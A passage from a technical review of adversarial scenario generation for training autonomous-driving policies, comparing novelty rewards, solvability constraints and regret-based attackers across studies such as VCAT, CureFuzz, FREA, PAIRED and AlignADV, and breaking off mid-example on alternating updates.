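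In the conference version, Cai and colleagues instead use the crash types to judge realism. They compare each attacker's mix of crashes with that of the random car, which stands in for natural traffic, and count VCAT as realistic because its mix is a close match. But a car with random controls is a poor model of how people drive.

The comparison also leaves out attackers with a dense reward, one that gives feedback at every step, such as the time-headway reward that Kuutti and colleagues used. Novelty was a large improvement over a reward that the attacker almost never received, but it may help much less when a developer can write a dense one.

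### The early dip and the right turn

Early in training, VCAT's crash rate fell before it rose. Cai and colleagues interpret this V shape as exploration. That is plausible, because a novelty reward can first draw the attacker towards unfamiliar but harmless driving. The dip could also come from unstable updates, because VCAT's published objective weakens PPO's protection against large policy changes. Running the same program with the novelty weight set to zero would help separate the two explanations. Either way, a developer who judged the attacker during the dip might stop training too soon.

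At the right turn, the standard TD3 and DDPG attackers, which had no novelty reward, caused slightly more crashes than VCAT. Both methods store past experience and learn from it repeatedly, so a few early crashes may have been enough for them to learn how to cause more. DDPG failed at the other two junctions, though, and VCAT was the more dependable attacker across all three.

### What retraining achieved

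For retraining, Cai and colleagues froze the attacker and let the vehicle learn by PPO. They reversed the attacker's objective, so the vehicle tried to raise its own value and lower the attacker's:

$$\max_\theta \left(V^{\text{veh}}(s) - V^{\text{att}}(s)\right)$$

Since the attacker earns reward only for a crash, the second term acts as an extra crash penalty for the vehicle.

The first version of the study reports four combinations of training and test. The numbers are non-crash rates in per cent.

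| Vehicle trained on | Tested on | Crossing | Right turn | Left turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random attacks | VCAT attacks | 16.4 ± 2.6 | 76.8 ± 3.9 | 57.1 ± 5.4 |
| DDPG attacks | VCAT attacks | 8.2 ± 1.6 | 82.0 ± 7.0 | 71.9 ± 3.3 |
| VCAT attacks | Random attacks | 98.0 ± 1.1 | 99.1 ± 0.2 | 97.3 ± 1.7 |
| VCAT attacks | TD3 attacks | 97.0 ± 1.4 | 89.2 ± 6.7 | 93.7 ± 3.9 |

The VCAT-trained vehicles score much higher, and Cai and colleagues conclude that VCAT makes vehicles more robust than the other training methods do. But only the vehicles in the upper two rows faced VCAT's attacker, so the gap may reflect the attackers as well as the training. If two training methods produced equally good vehicles, each might avoid 75% of crashes with a strong attacker and 95% with a weak one. Testing one vehicle against the strong attacker and the other against the weak one would then make the second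 look 20 points better.

### Reading the attack and retraining results together

The retraining table does not include the original vehicle's non-crash rates, which would serve as a baseline. Subtracting the attack experiment's crash rates from 100% gives those rates if both experiments used the same original vehicle and attackers and counted crashes in the same way. The study does not describe the two protocols in enough detail to confirm this.

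Under this assumption, the original vehicle already avoided a crash in 98.8%, 99.0% and 98.1% of episodes with the random car. After training with VCAT, it avoided one in 98.0%, 99.1% and 97.3%. The high scores on random attacks therefore show no gain from the training, though they suggest that it did little harm in these easy encounters.

The same calculation gives the original vehicle's resistance to VCAT's attacker. The next table compares this with the resistance of vehicles after different kinds of training, including one trained on normalising-flow attacks, which Cai and colleagues added in the conference version.

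| Training | Crossing | Right turn | Left turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original vehicle, calculated) | 16.6% | 76.2% | 54.0% |
| Random attacks | 16.4% | 76.8% | 57.1% |
| DDPG attacks | 8.2% | 82.0% | 71.9% |
| Normalising-flow attacks | 88.2% | 92.0% | 72.9% |
| VCAT attacks | not reported | not reported | not reported |

Training on random attacks barely changed the vehicle's resistance, as one would expect when a random attacker causes a crash in only one or two episodes out of a hundred. The close match between the first two rows gives some support to the assumption. Training on DDPG attacks helped at the two turns but halved the non-crash rate at the crossing, where the DDPG attacker had not learned to attack well.

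Most surprisingly, training against the normalising-flow attacker, which has no novelty reward, raised the vehicle's non-crash rate against VCAT's attacker at the crossing by about 72 points. A vehicle can therefore learn to avoid most crashes with VCAT's attacker at that junction without training against a novelty-seeking attacker. It is unknown whether training with VCAT would do better, because neither version of the study reports how the VCAT-trained vehicle performs against VCAT's attacker.

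Two other comparisons give better evidence for VCAT. At the right turn, the TD3 attacker caused slightly more crashes than VCAT's 23.8%, so the original vehicle avoided at most about 76% of its attacks. The VCAT-trained vehicle avoided 89.2%, a gain of at least 13 points against an attacker it had not trained with. This again depends on the shared protocol, and the margin of ± 6.7 is wide. At the other junctions, the study gives no numerical crash rate for TD3 against the original vehicle, so a high score there may only mean that the attacker was weak.

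The conference version also tests two retrained vehicles against the same attacker, the normalising flow. At the crossing, the VCAT-trained vehicle avoided a crash in 96.0% of episodes and the DDPG-trained vehicle in 18.0%. At the two turns, the VCAT-trained vehicle avoided a crash in 94.7% and 93.6% of episodes, and the DDPG-trained vehicle in 83.6% and 86.3%. This comparison needs no assumption about the attack experiment. VCAT leads by 11 and 7 points at the turns. Its lead is much larger at the crossing, but DDPG is a weak baseline there.

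The differences between the two versions call for caution. The conference version omits, without explanation, the tests of VCAT-trained vehicles on random and TD3 attacks and the test of DDPG-trained vehicles on VCAT attacks. In the first version, only the starting state of the random attacker's car is random, while in the second its controls are random throughout the episode. Every number for these two different attackers is nonetheless identical.

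### Comparisons that are missing

To show that novelty rewards make a safer vehicle, the study would have needed several further tests:

- **One test attacker for every training method.** The most useful addition would be a vehicle retrained against VCAT with the novelty weight set to zero. The researchers built that attacker for the ablation but report no vehicle trained against it, so the effect of novelty on the vehicle remains unmeasured.
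- **A fresh attacker.** Cai and colleagues do not report training a new attacker from scratch against the VCAT-trained vehicle. It may have learned to escape one frozen opponent while keeping weaknesses that a new one would find.
- **Ordinary driving.** The non-crash rate counts a vehicle that stops before the junction and never moves again as a success. The study does not report how many retrained vehicles completed the manoeuvre or how long they took.

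All the results also come from one group and one simulator, and they cover only encounters between two cars. Cai's online publication list includes no later study that retrains a vehicle. Mei and colleagues retrain one on generated attacks, but they select scenarios for what the vehicle can learn from them, not for novelty.

### Novelty in a search for crashes

Stronger evidence that novelty helps find failures comes from software testing. *Curiosity-Driven Testing for Sequential Decision-Making Process* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2025) presents CureFuzz, a fuzz-testing tool. Fuzz testing repeatedly makes small random changes to a program's input until something fails. In the driving simulator CARLA, the input is the starting position and angle of every car, so CureFuzz searches for dangerous starting conditions rather than training an attacker to drive.

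After each simulated drive, CureFuzz uses RND to compute the average novelty $N$ of the states that occurred. It combines this with the driving policy's total reward $R$ and with $B$, the distance between the final states when the start changes slightly:

$$E = e^{-aR} + e^{bN} + cB$$

Starting conditions with a higher $E$ are more likely to become the basis for the next change, so the search favours situations in which the policy drives badly, visits unfamiliar states or reacts strongly to small differences. The constants $a$, $b$ and $c$ set the balance among these three criteria.

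He et al. ran the search for 12 hours with and without the novelty term, on one driving policy trained by reinforcement learning and one trained by imitation. They counted crashes as different kinds if the crashes fell into different cells of a fine grid over the possible states.

| Driving policy | Crashes without novelty | Crashes with novelty | Kinds without novelty | Kinds with novelty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
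| Reinforcement learning | 46 | 295 | 27 | 89 |
| Imitation | 53 | 181 | 24 | 60 |

These are averages over repeated runs, and the effect is large for both policies. CureFuzz's lead over MDPFuzz, an earlier tool, depends on the novelty term. Without it, CureFuzz found fewer crashes than MDPFuzz's 120 and 86.

The gain in variety is less certain because it depends on how finely the grid is divided. With 100 divisions per dimension, CureFuzz found 89 kinds of crash for the first policy and MDPFuzz found 30. With five divisions, the numbers were 10 and 9. So many of the additional kinds may be small variations on crashes that MDPFuzz also found.

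He and colleagues also used the crashes to repair a learned controller. They chose a neural network that tells aircraft how to avoid each other, rather than a driving policy, because training a driver in CARLA can take more than a month. They inspected the crashes by hand, worked out the right actions, and trained the network further on them. A new search then found 73% fewer crashes.

Running the search again on the repaired network is a better test than replaying the old crashes, because the tool can find new weaknesses. But the researchers did not repair a second network with crashes found without the novelty reward, so the 73% shows that correcting failures helps but not how much the novelty reward contributed.

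### Curiosity in the vehicle instead of the attacker

An attacker's novelty reward measures what is new to the attacker, which may be familiar to the vehicle. Two studies from 2026 avoid this problem by using the vehicle's own networks to measure unfamiliarity.

Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving*, use curiosity to decide when a vehicle needs help. Their vehicle has a world model, a set of networks that predict the next state and the chance of a safety violation. Curiosity $C_t$ is the error in predicting the next state. A second signal, which they call fear, combines the predicted danger with the model's uncertainty. An expert takes over when fear exceeds a threshold:

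$$\tau_t = \tau_{\max} - \rho(C_t)\,(\tau_{\max} - \tau_{\min})$$

Here $\rho$ is curiosity rescaled relative to its recent values. Suppose the threshold can range from 0.3 to 0.8. In a familiar situation with $\rho = 0.1$, the threshold is 0.75, and in an unfamiliar one with $\rho = 0.9$, it is 0.35. A fear of 0.5 would exceed the threshold and bring in the expert only in the unfamiliar situation. The vehicle later learns from the expert's driving during these takeovers.

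Hu and colleagues report fewer safety violations in simulated driving and in tests with a real mobile robot. They do not use curiosity as a reward, so their results don't show whether a novelty-seeking attacker is better to train against. Their method suggests that a novelty measure could also be used to select the moments when a vehicle most needs instruction.

### Rewarding other cars for causing uncertainty

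*Uncertainty-Driven Self-Play for Robust Multi-Agent Driving Policies* comes closer to VCAT, because it rewards some road users for putting others in unfamiliar situations and then measures how well the resulting policy drives. Its method, UncArms, trains up to 32 cars at once, with one network controlling all of them. In each episode, half the cars drive normally and the other half are probing cars. A number in the network's input indicates each car's role.

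The program estimates uncertainty by running the network five times with different units switched off at random. If the five runs disagree about the value of the situation or about the best action, the car's uncertainty $U$ is high. A probing car $i$ earns a reward for the average change in uncertainty among its three nearest neighbours, on top of its normal driving reward:

$$r_i^{\text{probe}} = \frac{1}{3} \sum_{j \in \text{nearest three}} \left(U_j(t) - U_j(t-1)\right)$$

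If the neighbours' uncertainties rise from 0.2, 0.3 and 0.1 to 0.5, 0.3 and 0.4, the probing car earns 0.2, the average increase. Because the reward depends on the change, the probing car can't earn it merely by driving up to cars that are already uncertain. As the normal cars learn to handle a situation, their uncertainty there should fall, and the probing cars have to find another situation.

The study trained the policy on recorded scenes from Waymo. It then tested the policy on other Waymo scenes and, without further training, on the nuPlan and Argoverse 2 datasets. Every car drove normally in the tests. The table compares UncArms with ordinary self-play, in which no car is rewarded for probing. All numbers are percentages.

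| | Waymo | nuPlan | Argoverse 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 99.29 → 99.41 | 97.97 → 99.12 | 78.03 → 82.39 |
| Collision rate | 1.92 → 2.25 | 9.61 → 9.53 | 9.66 → 9.84 |
| Off-road rate | 0.87 → 1.13 | 1.36 → 1.15 | 30.07 → 26.67 |
| Did not finish | 0.24 → 0.20 | 1.27 → 0.44 | 1.25 → 0.69 |

UncArms improved the score on all three datasets, with the largest gains on the two it had not trained on. But collisions rose by about a sixth on Waymo and slightly on Argoverse 2, and hardly changed on nuPlan. The study argues that the score is more informative than collisions, since a car can avoid collisions by holding back, and that the extra Waymo collisions came from failed attempts to reach the goal.

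The published numbers do not fit this account. The study defines the score as the share of drives that reach the goal without a collision. The collision rate on nuPlan is 9.53%, so the score could be at most 90.47%, but it is reported as 99.12%. The two rates must have different bases, which the study does not explain. If they covered the same drives, failed attempts could explain few of the Waymo collisions, because only 0.28% of drives missed the goal. The results are fair evidence that UncArms helps a policy reach its goal on unfamiliar roads, but not that it makes the policy safer.

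Part of the improvement seems to come from the probing cars. Switching units off at random during ordinary self-play, without any probing, lowered the Waymo score from 99.29% to 98.50%, so the probing had to make up for that loss before it could produce a gain. Two methods that encourage varied driving without aiming at the policy's uncertainty also did worse than ordinary self-play, scoring 98.36% and 98.33% on Waymo with collision rates of 4.65% and 5.12%. But both methods vary how the policy itself drives, so they are not equivalent to an attacker with an undirected novelty reward.

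The tests measure how a vehicle drives among normal cars or in recorded traffic, conditions that VCAT's experiments largely leave out. The tests include no separately trained attacker, so it is still unknown whether practice with probing cars helps a vehicle withstand a deliberate attack.

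## Keeping the attacker's crashes avoidable

A novelty reward encourages the attacker to cause unfamiliar crashes, even ones that no driver could have prevented. Several methods therefore restrict the attacker to solvable scenarios, meaning dangerous situations that at least one driving policy could get through without crashing.

### Why an unavoidable crash teaches nothing

Suppose a vehicle can brake, swerve or keep going, and its policy chooses each with probability 1/3. In one situation, the attacker is so close that every action ends in a crash, with a return of −10. In another, the attacker leaves slightly more room and braking prevents the crash, for a return of 0.

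| Action | Return, crash unavoidable | Advantage | Return, braking works | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake | −10 | 0 | 0 | +6.67 |
| Swerve | −10 | 0 | −10 | −3.33 |
| Keep going | −10 | 0 | −10 | −3.33 |

Each advantage is the return minus the policy's average return, which is −10 in the first situation and −6.67 in the second. Policy-gradient training scales each change to the policy by the advantage. In the first situation every advantage is zero, so training changes nothing, even with a penalty of −1,000. In practice the program estimates advantages from samples, so its estimates for the first situation scatter around zero and push the policy in random directions.

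The same problem affects methods that don't use advantages. Mei and colleagues train their vehicle with TD3, which shifts each action in the direction that raises the estimated return. If the estimate is the same for every action, no direction raises it.

The argument holds only if every crash receives the same penalty. If the penalty grew with the speed of impact, braking would still have an advantage, and the vehicle could learn to crash more gently. The argument also applies only from the moment the crash becomes unavoidable. The vehicle's earlier actions still affect its return, so it can learn the wrong behavior from them.

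### How unavoidable crashes make a vehicle overcautious

A crash lowers the estimated value of the states that led to it, so training discourages the vehicle from entering them. Suppose a vehicle at a junction receives 5 for crossing, −10 for a crash and 0 for waiting. If a share $q$ of its crossings end in an unavoidable crash, crossing is worth

$$5(1-q) - 10q = 5 - 15q$$

Crossing is better than waiting only when $q$ is below 1/3. If the attacker rams the vehicle in 40% of crossings, crossing is worth −1 and the vehicle learns to wait. In ordinary traffic, where $q$ is close to 0, it then loses almost 5 at every junction by waiting.

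Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, observed a more extreme failure in a one-legged hopping robot. Their zero-sum attacker twisted the robot's joints. Over the first 300 training iterations, they raised the attacker's maximum force from 10% to 100% of the robot's own. The attacker could then make the task impossible, and the robot's reward stayed at zero for the rest of training.

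The evidence for this effect in driving is weaker. Zhang and colleagues found that the hand-written attacks they tested made the vehicle overly cautious, but they did not establish whether unavoidable crashes were the cause.

### Plausible attacks can be unsolvable

A traffic prior excludes attacks that people would be unlikely to carry out, but it doesn't ensure that the vehicle can avoid the remaining ones. For example, a driver could plausibly run a red light from behind a parked lorry, and the crash may be unavoidable. The prior can also exclude attacks that are easy to avoid, such as a car spinning in place 50 metres ahead. Nie and colleagues train their generator to produce attacks that are dangerous, realistic and on the road, but none of these criteria measures whether the vehicle can avoid the crash.

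Xiao, Yan and colleagues (2026) measured both properties in *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles*. For each crash, they kept the attacker's path fixed and replaced the vehicle's speed control with a model of a careful and competent driver, the standard set by UN Regulation 157 for automated lane keeping. They counted the crash as avoidable if the model avoided it. They also counted the time steps at which the attacker exceeded limits on acceleration, sideways acceleration or jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes).

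| Attack generator | Avoidable crashes | Time steps beyond the physical limits |
|---|---|---|
| STRIVE | 7.3% | 36.39% |
| Rule-based attacker inspired by CAT | 21.1% | 73.08% |
| SafeSim | 44.8% | 12.94% |
| CARS (Xiao and colleagues' method) | 88.7% | 0.04% |

The rule-based attacker moved far less plausibly than STRIVE but caused a larger share of avoidable crashes, so plausibility is a poor guide to whether a crash is avoidable. Plausibility and avoidability can still improve together. CARS rewards the attacker for approaching steadily and then crashing, with no term for whether the careful driver would escape. When Xiao and colleagues gave the generator a simpler model of possible movements, the share of avoidable crashes fell to 45.2% and the share of time steps beyond the limits rose to 27.40%.

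Whether a crash counts as avoidable also depends on the reference driver. Two other reference models avoided 79.7% and 97.1% of the crashes that CARS caused. All three models avoided the same 73.8% of crashes, and all three failed to avoid 2.2%. The models can brake but not swerve, so they miss some possible escapes. This may partly explain why the main model avoided only 57.5% of crashes at roundabouts.

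*Teach-to-Crash* (2026) uses a simpler rule. It labels a crash avoidable if, at any sampled moment shortly beforehand, the vehicle had at least 5 metres of space to the side or enough space ahead to stop. The required distance in metres, for a speed $v$ in metres per second, is

$$d_{\text{stop}} = \frac{v^2}{2 \times 6.5} + 1.5$$

At 15 m/s this is 18.8 metres. By this rule, 39.8% of crashes were avoidable in one set-up and 80.3% in another. When a learned controller replaced the simulator's autopilot in the first set-up, the share rose to 84.1%, so the share depends on the vehicle as well as the attacker. The rule is generous because it allows no reaction time and may count a crash as avoidable when the vehicle had room to stop only before there was any sign of danger.

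### Keeping the vehicle inside a feasible region

Chen, Lei and colleagues (2024), in *FREA*, limit the attacker during its own training. They define a violation function $h(s)$ that is −1 when all other vehicles are farther away than a threshold distance, and a positive number when one is closer. The feasibility value of a state is the worst violation that follows if the vehicle drives as well as possible:

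$$V_h(s) = \min_{\pi}\; \max_{t}\; h(s_t)$$

If $V_h(s) \le 0$, at least one policy can keep its distance from then on. These states form the largest feasible region. Data from a single driving policy would make this region look too small, because another policy might escape where that one fails. Chen and colleagues therefore learn $V_h$ from recorded drives by several algorithms, both safe and unsafe, before training the attacker.

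The attacker then learns by PPO, with an advantage that depends on where the vehicle is:

$$A = \begin{cases} A^{\text{att}} & \text{if the vehicle is in the region before and after the step} \\ -A_h & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $A^{\text{att}}$ is the attacker's ordinary advantage, and $A_h$ measures how much the step worsens the vehicle's feasibility. Suppose the vehicle's feasibility value is −0.4. If a cut-in raises it to −0.1, the vehicle can still escape, and the attacker is still trained on its own reward. If a sharper cut-in raises it to 0.5, the attacker's advantage is $-(0.5 + 0.4) = -0.9$, so training discourages that cut-in.

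The published formula has a plus sign in front of $A_h$, which would reward the attacker for making the situation worse. The sign is probably a mistake, because the paper's text describes the opposite aim and the results agree with the text.

Chen and colleagues tested a fixed driving program at intersections on two maps in CARLA. The infeasible ratio measures how much the attacks put the vehicle outside the feasible region.

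| Attacker | Collisions, Town05 | Infeasible ratio, Town05 | Collisions, Town02 | Infeasible ratio, Town02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO without a limit | 37.5% | 35.56% | 30.0% | 51.18% |
| PPO with a fixed penalty for leaving the region | 11.25% | 34.92% | 24.29% | 45.36% |
| FREA | 5.0% | 31.10% | 5.71% | 27.18% |

FREA greatly reduced collisions while still causing more near misses than ordinary traffic, which is good evidence that a feasibility limit can turn crashes into near misses. The evidence that the remaining attacks were solvable is weaker, since the infeasible ratio stayed near 30%. However, a vehicle outside the feasible region doesn't necessarily crash, because the region also excludes close approaches. Chen and colleagues also acknowledge that, because they had little recorded data, the learned region changes with the training settings. They did not retrain the vehicle, so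 it remains unknown whether training on these near misses would improve it more than training on the crashes they replaced.

### Rewarding the attacker for regret

Another remedy is to compare the vehicle's policy with a second policy in the same situation. Regret is the best possible policy's return minus the return of the vehicle's policy. In the following example, the second policy stands in for the best one, a safe drive returns 10, and a crash returns −10.

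| Situation | Second policy | Vehicle | Zero-sum attacker's reward | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 10 | 10 | −10 | 0 |
| Dangerous but solvable | 10 | −10 | 10 | 20 |
| Unavoidable crash | −10 | −10 | 10 | 0 |

A zero-sum attacker earns the same reward whether or not the vehicle could have avoided the crash. An attacker rewarded for regret gains nothing from an unavoidable crash, because regret is measured against a second policy, which crashes too.

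Dennis and colleagues turned this into a training method, PAIRED, with three learners. An adversary designs an environment, and the policy under training (the protagonist) and a second policy (the antagonist) each attempt it several times. PAIRED estimates regret as the antagonist's best return minus the protagonist's average return. Training adjusts the adversary and the antagonist to increase regret and the protagonist to reduce it. If quick solutions earn more, the adversary gains most from the easiest task that the protagonist fails, because the antagonist scores highest there. As the protagonist improves, the adversary has to design harder tasks.

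Dennis and colleagues had an attacker build small mazes by placing walls, a starting point and a goal, then tested the protagonists in mazes designed by a person. In Labyrinth, PAIRED's protagonists reached the goal in 40% of trials, compared with 10% after training against a zero-sum attacker and none after training in random mazes. In a second test maze, called Maze, the rates were 18%, 0% and 0%. In the hopper test, the regret-seeking attacker kept the task possible without a hand-set limit on its force. These results support rewarding the attacker for regret over using the zero-sum reward, but they come from simple worlds without traffic.

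PAIRED depends on a capable antagonist. If the antagonist also fails in a solvable situation, the estimated regret is 0 and the adversary earns no reward for proposing that situation again. Many later methods drop the antagonist and estimate regret from the agent's own value function. *No Regrets* (Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) tested two common estimates on 2,500 layouts for a simulated robot that navigates by laser range readings. Neither reliably identified the layouts that the robot solved only some of the time. One rose slightly with the robot's success rate, so training guided by it would spend time on layouts the robot had already mastered. Rutherford and colleagues suspect that the robot's poor value estimates were the cause.

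They recommend a simpler score called learnability. If $p$ is the share of attempts that succeed,

$$\text{learnability} = p(1-p)$$

This score is 0.25 when the agent succeeds in half of its attempts, 0.09 when it succeeds in 90% of them, and 0 when it always succeeds or always fails. An unsolvable situation therefore scores 0, but so does a solvable one that the agent has not yet solved, which a good antagonist might have shown to be solvable.

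Scores of this kind also work for driving at a large scale. *Scaling Curriculum Learning For Autonomous Driving* (Koprulu, Paz and colleagues, 2026) used them to select recorded Waymo scenes for training a policy that controlled all the cars. With 1,000 scenes, the policy reached a 99% success rate a billion steps earlier than with uniform sampling, and in 77% less time. With 80,000 scenes, selecting by learnability reduced the number of steps by 72%, but simply favouring crowded scenes worked equally well. The study had no attacker, and most scenes were presumably solvable because people had driven through them. It therefore supports selecting scenes by difficulty more than it supports removing impossible ones.

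### Training the generator to prefer solvable attacks

AlignADV, the method Mei and colleagues published in June 2026, replaces the learning antagonist with a fixed expert and uses it before the vehicle's training begins. As in CAT, the attack generator proposes 32 paths for another car in each recorded scene. The expert drives through the scene once for each path the other car could take. An attack counts as solvable if the expert avoids a collision and completes at least 85% of its route.

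The expert follows hand-written rules and is given every other car's exact future path. It predicts its own movement and checks whether its outline will overlap with another car's. If it predicts a collision from the front or side, it brakes. If a car is about to hit it from behind and the road ahead is clear, it accelerates.

These tests produce pairs of attacks, each with a solvable winner $w$ and an unsolvable loser $l$. Mei and colleagues leave out scenes in which all 32 paths are solvable. If no path in a scene is solvable, the winner is instead the path on which the expert got noticeably further along its route.

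Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method used to align language models with people's preferences, then adjusts the generator. Let $G$ be the probability that the generator gives to a path and $G_0$ the probability before the adjustment. For each pair, training minimises

$$L = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{G(w)}{G_0(w)} - \beta \log\frac{G(l)}{G_0(l)}\right)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. At the start both ratios are 1 and the loss is 0.693. If training doubles the winner's probability and halves the loser's, the logarithms are 0.693 and −0.693. With Mei and colleagues' setting of $\beta = 0.05$, the number in brackets is 0.069 and the loss falls to 0.659. Because $\beta$ is small, the generator can move far from its original behaviour before the loss levels off.

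After this training, unsolvable attacks fell from 606 (3.95%) to 20 (0.13%). The attacks remained about as dangerous, with an average minimum time to collision of 0.582 seconds before and 0.577 seconds after. The variety of paths also hardly changed.

This is a clear success by the expert's standard, but the percentages probably understate how often unsolvable attacks occurred in training. They are consistent with a total of 15,360 candidate paths, or 32 for each of the study's 480 scenes. The vehicle faces only some of these paths, because AlignADV, like CAT, picks the candidate most likely to cause a crash. Unsolvable paths may be much more common among the chosen attacks than among the candidates, and the expert does not check the chosen attack again during the vehicle's training.

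### Choosing scenes by the vehicle's predicted success

AlignADV also decides which scenes the vehicle should practise. A separate network predicts the chance $\hat{p}$ that the current policy will get through a scene, without running the whole simulation. It uses three kinds of information:

- **The policy's general behaviour.** The program presents the policy with 149 standard situations and records its steering and acceleration in each. Mei and colleagues call the result a behavioural fingerprint.
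- **Its response to this scene.** The program takes 20 moments from an earlier drive through the scene, including the most dangerous ones, and records what the current policy would do.
- **The quality of that response.** The policy's own value estimates, and those of two previously trained policies, give a score to each of these actions.

Mei and colleagues trained the predictor on the results of policies saved at different stages of learning. It was right in 72.9% of all cases. Among the 10% of cases where it was most confident of failure, it was right in 88.5%. Without the fingerprint, the figures were only slightly lower, at 72.8% and 87.4%.

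Every 25,000 training steps, the program gives each scene a weight of $1-\hat{p}$, where $\hat{p}$ is the predicted success rate, and samples scenes in proportion to their weights. If three scenes have predicted success rates of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, the vehicle trains on them 7%, 33% and 60% of the time.

This weight is highest for scenes in which the vehicle always fails, whereas learnability would be zero for them. The sampler therefore relies on the generator to keep unsolvable attacks out. Suppose the vehicle succeeds in 70% of drives through solvable scenes and never in unsolvable ones. The sampler would then select unsolvable scenes about 12% of the time if they made up 3.95% of the library, and about 0.4% of the time if they made up 0.13%.

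### How much AlignADV improved the vehicle

Mei and colleagues trained vehicles on 382 Waymo scenes and tested them on another 98. The table gives averages over several training runs, with standard deviations for the crash rates.

| Training | Crash rate, normal traffic | Crash rate, under attack | Route completed, normal traffic | Route completed, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log replay | 18.65 ± 2.70% | 40.31 ± 1.49% | 73.69% | 65.77% |
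| CAT | 15.95 ± 1.30% | 35.77 ± 1.95% | 75.73% | 67.68% |
| Solvable attacks | 14.79 ± 2.57% | 33.27 ± 1.34% | 77.84% | 70.10% |
| Solvable attacks and sampler | 11.80 ± 1.78% | 31.37 ± 3.51% | 79.30% | 71.66% |

The complete method gave the best result in every column. In normal traffic it reduced the crash rate by 4.15 percentage points compared with CAT. Solvable attacks accounted for 1.16 points of this reduction and the sampler for 2.99, or 72%. The solvability gain is smaller than the standard deviation of either result, and in a test of 98 scenes it equals about one crash. Under attack, solvability accounted for 2.50 points and the sampler for 1.90. The 2.50-point gain is more convincing, although the two results still overlap within their standard deviations.

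The sampler's benefit seems to come from predicting the current policy's success. Mei and colleagues also tried a fixed ranking of scenes by difficulty and a sampler based on the vehicle's past results. With the same solvable attacks, these gave crash rates of 14.70% and 14.85% in normal traffic, almost the same as random sampling. But they did not test the new sampler with CAT's original attacks, so it is unclear whether the sampler needs solvable attacks to work.

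The study also reports how many steps training took to reach target crash rates of 16% in normal traffic and 36% under attack.

| Training | Steps to target, normal traffic | Steps to target, under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Log replay | not reached | not reached |
| CAT | 950,002 | 950,002 |
| Solvable attacks | 692,842 | 894,846 |
| Solvable attacks and sampler | 564,274 | 656,094 |

To reach the target crash rates, the complete method needed 40.6% fewer steps than CAT in normal traffic and 30.9% fewer under attack. CAT only just met those targets near the end of a million-step run, finishing with crash rates of 15.95% and 35.77%, so the savings might have been quite different with easier targets.

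The CAT-trained vehicle completed more of its route than the vehicle trained on log replay, so any unsolvable attacks it met did not make it timid overall. Removing those attacks increased route completion in normal traffic by another 2.11 points. This agrees with the theory that unavoidable crashes encourage caution, but the effect was small in this experiment.

### An expert that knows the future

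The expert can mislabel attacks in two ways. Because it responds to danger only by braking or accelerating along its route, it may label an attack unsolvable when the vehicle could have swerved. It may also treat an attack as solvable when only a driver who knew the future could have escaped, which is a more serious error.

Suppose the vehicle is travelling at 15 m/s and a car pulls out of a side road and stops across its lane, 12 metres ahead. Braking to a stop at 6.5 m/s² takes 17.3 metres, so a vehicle that starts braking when the car appears will hit it. The expert has advance information that the car will pull out, so it brakes earlier, avoids the crash and labels the attack solvable.

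*Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) analyses the same difficulty for an adversary that maximises regret. For example, an agent in a T-shaped maze may be unable to see which arm contains the goal. The right choice earns 1 and the wrong one −1, so the agent averages 0 by guessing, while a policy that knows the answer earns 1. The agent's regret is the difference between the two, which is 1, and training cannot reduce it. In ordinary mazes, which the agent can still learn to solve, regret is at most 0.9. The adversary will therefore keep choosing the T-shaped maze, and the agent will stop learning.

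AlignADV's sampler could have a similar problem. If the expert approves an attack that the vehicle cannot foresee, the vehicle keeps failing, its predicted success stays low and the scene keeps a high weight. The vehicle might still learn something useful, such as slowing down near side roads, but it might also become too cautious. The count of 20 unsolvable attacks does not include such attacks, because the expert escaped them.

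A reference driver that reacts only to what it can observe, as in Xiao and colleagues' test, would give a fairer measure of whether a crash is avoidable. It would need to steer as well as brake, or it would reject attacks that the vehicle could avoid by swerving. Mei and colleagues suggest replacing their rule-based expert with several more advanced ones. These could find more ways to escape, but they would still label some unavoidable crashes as avoidable if they also knew where the other cars were going.

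## Updating the attacker as the vehicle learns

AlignADV's sampler follows the vehicle's progress, but its attack generator stays fixed while the vehicle trains. An attack that worked at the start may be harmless later, while the vehicle still has weaknesses that the generator seldom targets. To avoid this, a developer can alternate between updating the attacker and the vehicle, or train the vehicle against several attackers that keep learning.

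### How a frozen attacker goes stale

Suppose a frozen attacker makes the vehicle crash in 80% of episodes, and retraining lowers this to 2%. A batch of 100 episodes then contains about two crashes instead of 80, so the vehicle has little left to learn from. Successful retraining therefore recreates the rarity problem that Liu and Feng described in natural traffic.

The vehicle can also pick up habits that make sense only against that attacker. Vinitsky, Du and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations*, give the example of a robot that learns to walk east while an attacker acts as a side wind. If the wind always comes from the north, the robot learns to push north at every step. When the wind stops, the robot keeps pushing and may lose its balance.

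An attacker can adapt to the vehicle even if its network is never retrained. CAT keeps its motion predictor fixed but chooses each path using the vehicle's latest drives, so its attacks change as the vehicle learns. However, it can choose only among the paths the predictor proposes. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* argues that this becomes a limit as the vehicle improves, because the paths that still defeat it are so unusual that a fixed predictor rarely proposes them.

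### How alternating updates can go in circles

Alternating updates keep the attacker adapted to the current vehicle, but the two may keep reacting to each other without making progress. In a simple example, let $x$ be how strongly the vehicle tends to swerve left (negative values mean right), and let $y$ be how much more room the attacker leaves on the left than on the right. The vehicle's return is $xy$, so the vehicle gains by swerving towards the side with more room, and the attacker gains by leaving less room on the side the vehicle prefers. The only equilibrium is $x = y = 0$, where neither has a preference that the other can exploit.

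The players start at $x = 1$ and $y = 0$ and take turns with a step size of 0.1:

$$x \leftarrow x + 0.1\,y, \qquad y \leftarrow y - 0.1\,x$$

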